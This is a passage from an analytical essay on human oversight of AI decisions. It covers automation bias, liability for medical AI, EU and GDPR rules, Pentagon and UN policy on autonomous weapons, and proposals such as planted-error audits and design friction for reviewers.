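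Telling participants that half of the AI's alerts were false made a large difference in the story about the bleed. The AI's correct alert no longer counted clearly against the radiologist. The effect was much weaker in the cancer story and may have been due to chance, so a lawyer could not rely on the error rate as a defence. Only about 130 people read each version of each story, so the individual percentages are uncertain by roughly eight points either way.

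Participants in both experiments read a short scenario and answered alone, without hearing expert witnesses or arguing with other jurors as they would in a trial. Some real cases also settle before trial, often because of what lawyers expect a jury to do. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how the AI's advice shifts people's first reactions than of how many doctors would lose in court.

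### From optional advice to the expected standard

Suppose an AI flags possible bleeds on 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and it is right about five. If she orders a further check for every patient, 95 will get one they didn't need, but few of them will sue. If she trusts her own reading, she will miss five bleeds, and if a patient sues, the jury will probably learn that the AI flagged the bleed. The jury won't hear about the 95 false alerts she rightly dismissed unless her lawyer explains them.

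Following the alerts may well be good medicine when the further check is quick and safe, but it is less clearly right when the check is a biopsy. Fear of a lawsuit pushes the radiologist to follow the alerts in either case.

This could gradually change what the law expects of doctors without new legislation. If some doctors follow the AI because they fear a jury, others may copy them until most competent doctors follow it. Because courts define the standard of care by what competent doctors do, a doctor who departs from the AI would then have to explain why. In practice, doctors would treat formally optional advice as mandatory, much as the Canadian judges and American doctors already treated their risk scores.

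This is still a prediction, because few courts have ruled on such cases. Existing law also gives doctors a reason not to defer to software. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software, because doctors must verify critical information themselves. A doctor could therefore be held liable either for ignoring a correct alert or for accepting a wrong one. This gives her a strong reason to record why she agreed or disagreed with an alert, but no guidance on whether to follow it.

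### Sharing liability for surgery

Surgeons generally accept final responsibility for the patient, as "captain of the ship", according to a white paper, first released in 2025, that Hashimoto and colleagues wrote for SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons. A surgeon can be negligent for following a recommendation that a reasonably careful colleague would have recognised as wrong. The paper also describes how the company and the hospital could be liable.

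A company may have trained its software on biased data, tested it poorly or failed to warn surgeons that nobody had validated it for certain patients. A hospital may have bought a system without vetting it, skipped an update or kept using it after its performance declined. Surgeons often can't detect these failures during an operation. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that surgeons cannot fully examine the reasoning behind many AI models' outputs. Making surgeons answer for everything would therefore turn them into the crumple zone that Elish describes.

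Contracts can also change who pays. In a hypothetical case, a jury awards a patient $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the software company, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the surgeon. If the hospital had signed an enforceable agreement to cover the company's losses, it would pay $800,000 and the company would pay nothing. The company would then have little financial reason to improve its software, even though the jury found it most at fault.

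The paper recommends that hospitals appoint a committee to review AI systems, audit their performance regularly and certify surgeons to use particular tools. Certification would teach surgeons where a system is known to fail, which is more useful than a general warning to stay alert. It could also create a new ground for lawsuits. The paper suggests that an uncertified surgeon who doesn't disclose this to the patient might breach the rules on informed consent, even if he operated competently.

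The authors are mostly surgeons, and their proposals would give professional societies like theirs a larger role. In the 2025 version, Hashimoto and colleagues disclose that the lead author is a consultant for Medtronic, which makes surgical equipment. Their account of shared liability is still plausible, but no verdict in the lawsuits over strokes after TruDi operations has tested it.

Dividing liability like this would close much of Matthias's gap in practice, because a patient can receive compensation without proving that any one person could have predicted the error. It would help less when people cannot find out what happened. The families in Minab still have no public account of who approved the strike on the school because the Pentagon has withheld its report, not because a machine learned something unpredictable.

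### Whether the public has become more accepting

If people were getting used to machine decisions, repeated polls should show it. The polling company Ipsos asked people in many countries about weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention.

| Ipsos poll | Countries | Opposed | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% |
| 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% |
| 2020 | 28 | 62% | 21% |

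Acceptance did not grow over those years. Opposition may not have grown much either, because the set of countries changed between polls and the last two results are almost the same. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants such weapons banned, commissioned the 2018 and 2020 polls. This matters more for the level of opposition than for the trend, because the level depends on how the question describes the weapons. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Horowitz found that Americans became more supportive if they read that the weapons would protect their own troops.

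All three polls were taken before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Years of news about drones since then may have changed people's minds in either direction.

There is less evidence about surgery. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults, 40% said they would want AI-based robots used in their own surgery, and 59% said they would not. A single survey can't show whether attitudes were changing. Gnambs and Appel (2019), in *Are Robots Becoming Unpopular?*, compared repeated European surveys and found that attitudes towards robots became more negative between 2012 and 2017. Their result covers robots in general, including those at work, and people who dislike working with robots may still welcome them in surgery.

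The use of robots in hospitals is a poor substitute for such polls as a measure of public opinion. Patients who agree to an operation with today's surgical robots are mostly accepting a machine that copies a surgeon's hand movements, and they may object to one that makes cuts on its own. The people who run a system can also get used to it without the public changing its mind, as seems to have happened in air defence.

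## Laws that require a human to decide

Lawmakers have mostly responded to machine decisions by requiring a person to take part in them. The rules vary in how much that person has to do, and several are voluntary or not yet in force.

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires of people | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Important decisions about individuals | No decision by software alone, with exceptions | In force since 2018 |
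| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk civilian AI | Overseers who can understand, override and stop the system | Starts in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Work organised through apps | A human decision before a worker loses an account | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | US autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Internal Pentagon policy |
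| Political Declaration (2023) | Military AI of the states that endorse it | Training to reduce automation bias, among other steps | Voluntary |
| UN weapons talks | Weapons that select and attack targets themselves | Human judgement and control | No agreed instrument |

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

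The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR leaves a gap. If a bank's software refuses a loan and a clerk clicks "confirm", the bank can argue that a person decided. Van Kolfschooten (2024) notes in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* that legal scholars have severely criticised the article as ineffective in practice.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, when it interpreted the article for the first time. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender had refused her one. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise, the agency could deny having made any decision, and the lender could not explain how the score was calculated.

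Under this ruling, a person's signature does not prove that a person made the decision. But the court did not say how much reliance on a score is too much. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, that rate does not show whether its clerks copied the scores or read each file and agreed with them.

A court can also look at what the reviewers did. In April 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam found that humans had played little more than a symbolic part in Uber's decisions to cut off several drivers for alleged fraud, and it treated the decisions as automated.

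Van Kolfschooten considers whether patients could use Article 22 too. She describes diagnostic software that sorts images into positive and negative, and shows a doctor the original image only in borderline cases. Nobody reviews the other results, so they look like automated decisions even though a doctor works with the system every day. But a right to refuse such software is of little use if the hospital offers no alternative, or if patients don't know that the hospital uses AI. It is unclear whether doctors have to tell them.

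### What the EU expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further by specifying what the human overseer must be able to do. It applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including many used to hire people, manage workers or assess credit. Companies must design these systems so that an overseer can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

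Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. In Skitka's flight simulator, students who had learned about the bias still followed 43% of the wrong directions. The Act sets no minimum review time per case and no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A company might therefore try to comply by providing a training course and an override button, even if its staff approve every case.

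The Act is stricter about software that identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt the police and border authorities. Two people who check the images without seeing each other's answers should catch more errors than one, unless they find the same faces hard to tell apart.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. They will start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The European Commission had argued that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed. The delay could be worthwhile if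 those standards specify how to test whether an overseer catches errors, but standards that only list training topics would add little.

The more specific Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, but generally not warehouse employees like Amazon's pickers. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can demand reasons and request a review, and the platform must answer that request within two weeks. The people who oversee the algorithms must have the authority to override them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

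EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Where a government missed the deadline, a courier normally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform, although the Commission can take the government to court. Even with the law in place, a manager who closes 200 accounts in an afternoon might comply with the requirement for a human decision. The written reasons and the right to a review seem more valuable than that requirement, because they give the worker a chance to show that the data are wrong.

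### Weapons rules and the software they leave out

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. The main American policy, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them, but the directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

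Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover decision-support systems. In the memo, written after the Pentagon had used such software in Iran, they argue that officials wrongly assume it preserves human judgement because a person still authorises the attack. In their example, an analyst receives a ranked list of targets with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm, picks one and asks for ways to strike it. The analyst chooses only among options that the software has already found, ranked and described. The directive covers a drone that steers itself to a vehicle its pilot has marked, but not software like Maven, which recommended the school in Minab as a target.

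Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to such software. They want legal reviews of the software, logs that let investigators reconstruct its output, and a named person accountable for each engagement. They would also require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage.

This last requirement is hard to meet. Reviewing 1,000 targets at each of five stages, at ten minutes per review, would take about 833 hours. Without enough staff for that, the word "carefully" would change little. Naming an accountable person could also create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, unless that person has the time and power to stop a strike.

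The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It is broader and includes decision-support systems. The states agree to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. But the declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors.

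### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the treaty's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for states to take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

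The draft covered only weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening. It would therefore not cover an analyst who approves names from Lavender. Nobody approves each target for the weapons it does cover, so automation bias would have to occur in other decisions. For example, a commander might overestimate how well a weapon recognises civilians, or a supervisor might fail to stop an attack because no alarm has sounded. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed the clause but asked states to discuss where the risk would arise and what would prevent it.

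The experts' definition does address one of Bode's worries, that many drones have a dormant ability to attack on their own. According to a UN transcript of the experts' last session, the chair said the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its main function or its designers' intentions. He also said that a weapon can fall outside the definition if the attackers themselves have picked out a particular formation of vehicles. It falls within the definition if they specify only a category, such as tanks, and the software decides which ones to attack.

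*Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a UN transcript of the same session, records delegates disagreeing about how firm the clauses on bias should be. Ukraine wanted "must" instead of "should", because it considers reducing bias part of the precautions that the laws of war already require. Peru preferred "to the extent feasible" over "as much as possible".

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others had weakened it. The text still affirmed the need for human control and judgement but no longer referred to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch does not list the clause on automation bias among the deletions, but it may also have been removed.

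The other deletions matter for human review because a commander who can't predict how a weapon will behave can't judge whether it is safe to launch, and investigators who can't trace a decision will struggle to learn from a mistake. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross had argued for keeping these requirements.

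The Red Cross also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Those objects stay military however they are used, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry civilians in the afternoon. The school in Minab had also changed use, having once been part of a naval base. Such a rule would leave operators with less to judge, which may be more reliable than asking them to exercise judgement in seconds.

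Some governments that accepted the report read its references to control narrowly. Türkiye stated for the record that these references set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. Russia told a September preparatory meeting that states should choose the forms of control themselves, according to the UN's transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In March the United States had rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Under the American wording, an operator's honesty and diligence would matter more than whether the operator could affect the outcome, and the crew that shot down the Tornado might well have met that standard.

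In November a review conference had to decide what to do with the report. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a proposal.

The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate to develop an instrument within two years. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The experts may recommend making the instrument a binding protocol, and the UN's disarmament chief said this was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). States are closer to a common text, but the talks have not yet produced any new obligations.

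### Green's objection to oversight duties

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring a human to check an algorithm's decisions can do harm. Of the 41 policies he examined, some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

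Green first argues that people cannot do the checking these policies require. They follow wrong advice and override correct advice, and explanations don't reliably help. He then argues that the policies make flawed systems easier to adopt, because an agency can answer complaints about its software by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If a decision turns out badly, the agency and the software company can blame that official.

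Eric Loomis objected to a Wisconsin judge's use of COMPAS, a commercial program that scored his risk of reoffending by a method the company kept secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores, partly because they would receive written warnings about them and would still have to use their own discretion, since the scores could not be decisive. The court had no evidence that the warnings would change how judges used the program.

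The best reply is that imperfect checking still helps people. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, and its software alone would get 500 of them wrong. If reviewers catch 35% of those errors, the share of wrong directions that Skitka's students did not follow, 175 people avoid a wrong decision and 325 do not. (This leaves out right decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn.)

Whether that reply succeeds depends on what the agency would have done without the reviewers. If it would have used the software anyway, the reviewers prevent 175 errors. But suppose its officials made only 300 errors a year before it had the software, and it could introduce the software only by promising human review. Then the promise has led to 25 more errors a year. Green's objection is strongest where the promise of oversight is the reason a system gets approved.

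Oversight duties also give courts something to enforce. The Uber drivers could challenge symbolic review only because the law required more. The experiments with soldiers suggest that people don't always defer to machines, so the first step in Green's argument is too sweeping if it means that nobody can check one.

Green makes a stronger case that agencies should have to prove that human oversight works. He wants them to justify using an algorithm at all, support their proposed form of oversight with evidence, and submit both to public review before adoption. A legislature could require this in addition to human review. For secret military systems, an independent body with security clearance might have to conduct the review in place of the public.

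Küsters and Conradie (2026) make a related criticism of military targeting in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*. They argue that oversight nominally meets the requirement for a human in the loop, but incentives, automation bias, political pressure and opaque systems undermine it. Some of these factors are easier to change than human psychology.

### Time and the power to refuse

A rule can easily set a minimum time per case, but staff can satisfy it by leaving a file open while they do something else. A limit on the number of cases is harder to evade. If ten reviewers each have six hours a day for reading and a proper review takes ten minutes, they can review 360 cases a day. If the software produces 1,000, the other 640 have to wait, or a manager has to decide openly that nobody will review them. The manager would be responsible for that decision, which may sometimes be justified, for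 example when the cases are low-risk.

Before setting a limit, an organisation could ask experienced staff to review a few hundred old cases without time pressure, and see which evidence revealed the errors and how long it took to find.

Reviewers also need to be able to reject a machine's recommendation without being worse off for it. An organisation that makes them justify every override could require the same short explanation for a random sample of approvals. It could also adopt the Platform Work Directive's ban on punishing overseers for overriding decisions. The ban is hard to enforce if managers can quietly give frequent objectors worse shifts or deny them promotion, so someone outside the reviewer's chain of command should hear complaints.

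### Planted errors and override records

Airport security software already tests screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then notifying the screener that the weapon was fictional. A benefits office or a hospital could do much the same with invented cases, as long as it removed them before anyone acted on them. Planting false entries in target lists would be safer in exercises than in real operations.

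The planted errors must resemble real ones. If an auditor had added women's names to Lavender's list, officers who checked only whether a target was a man would have scored very well. Adding men who had inherited a militant's phone would have shown how little those officers could catch. The auditor should also include correct recommendations that look odd.

Small audits can only roughly estimate how often staff catch errors. If staff catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. An audit of that size can expose rubber-stamping, but it can't detect a slight decline from one month to the next.

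Records of overrides take less work to collect, but they are easy to misread. Suppose a machine gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. One reviewer overrides exactly those 50, while another overrides 50 at random and catches two or three errors. Both have an override rate of 5%. To tell them apart, the organisation has to check which overrides were right and follow up some of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine.

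A useful record would include the reviewer's answer before seeing the machine's advice, the evidence they opened, and their final decision with a reason. Collecting a first answer takes time, so an organisation might do it only for a random sample. It should keep the records away from managers who set reviewers' individual performance targets. Otherwise reviewers may override the machine less often, and the records will make it look more accurate than it is.

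### Designs that slow people down

Software can also make people think before they agree with its output. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two such designs for tasks without tight time limits. A Reflection Machine prompts users to examine their own reasoning, such as by asking a radiologist which features of a nodule make it look benign. A defeater is a warning that a particular output may be wrong, and the user must then look at other evidence before deciding. In Minab, a defeater might have shown the planners a recent picture of the playground next to the label "IRGC facility".

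Some experimental evidence supports this kind of friction. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it or ask for it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction may well remove the friction.

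The word "Verify" had no effect in Skitka's experiment, perhaps because it appeared with every direction and required no action from the students. To work, a prompt to question the machine's advice would have to appear less often and require a specific action, such as opening an image. Even then, staff may learn to click through it, as the commanders reportedly did with prompts to recheck old intelligence before the Minab strike.

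Friction also takes time. An extra 20 seconds on each of 1,000 cases adds about five and a half hours of work, so it makes sense to concentrate friction on cases where the machine's confidence is low or a mistake would be serious. But if only some cases carry warnings, reviewers may assume that the others are safe. Because a machine can be wrong even when its confidence is high, an organisation should also slow reviewers down on a random sample of the cases that carry no warning.
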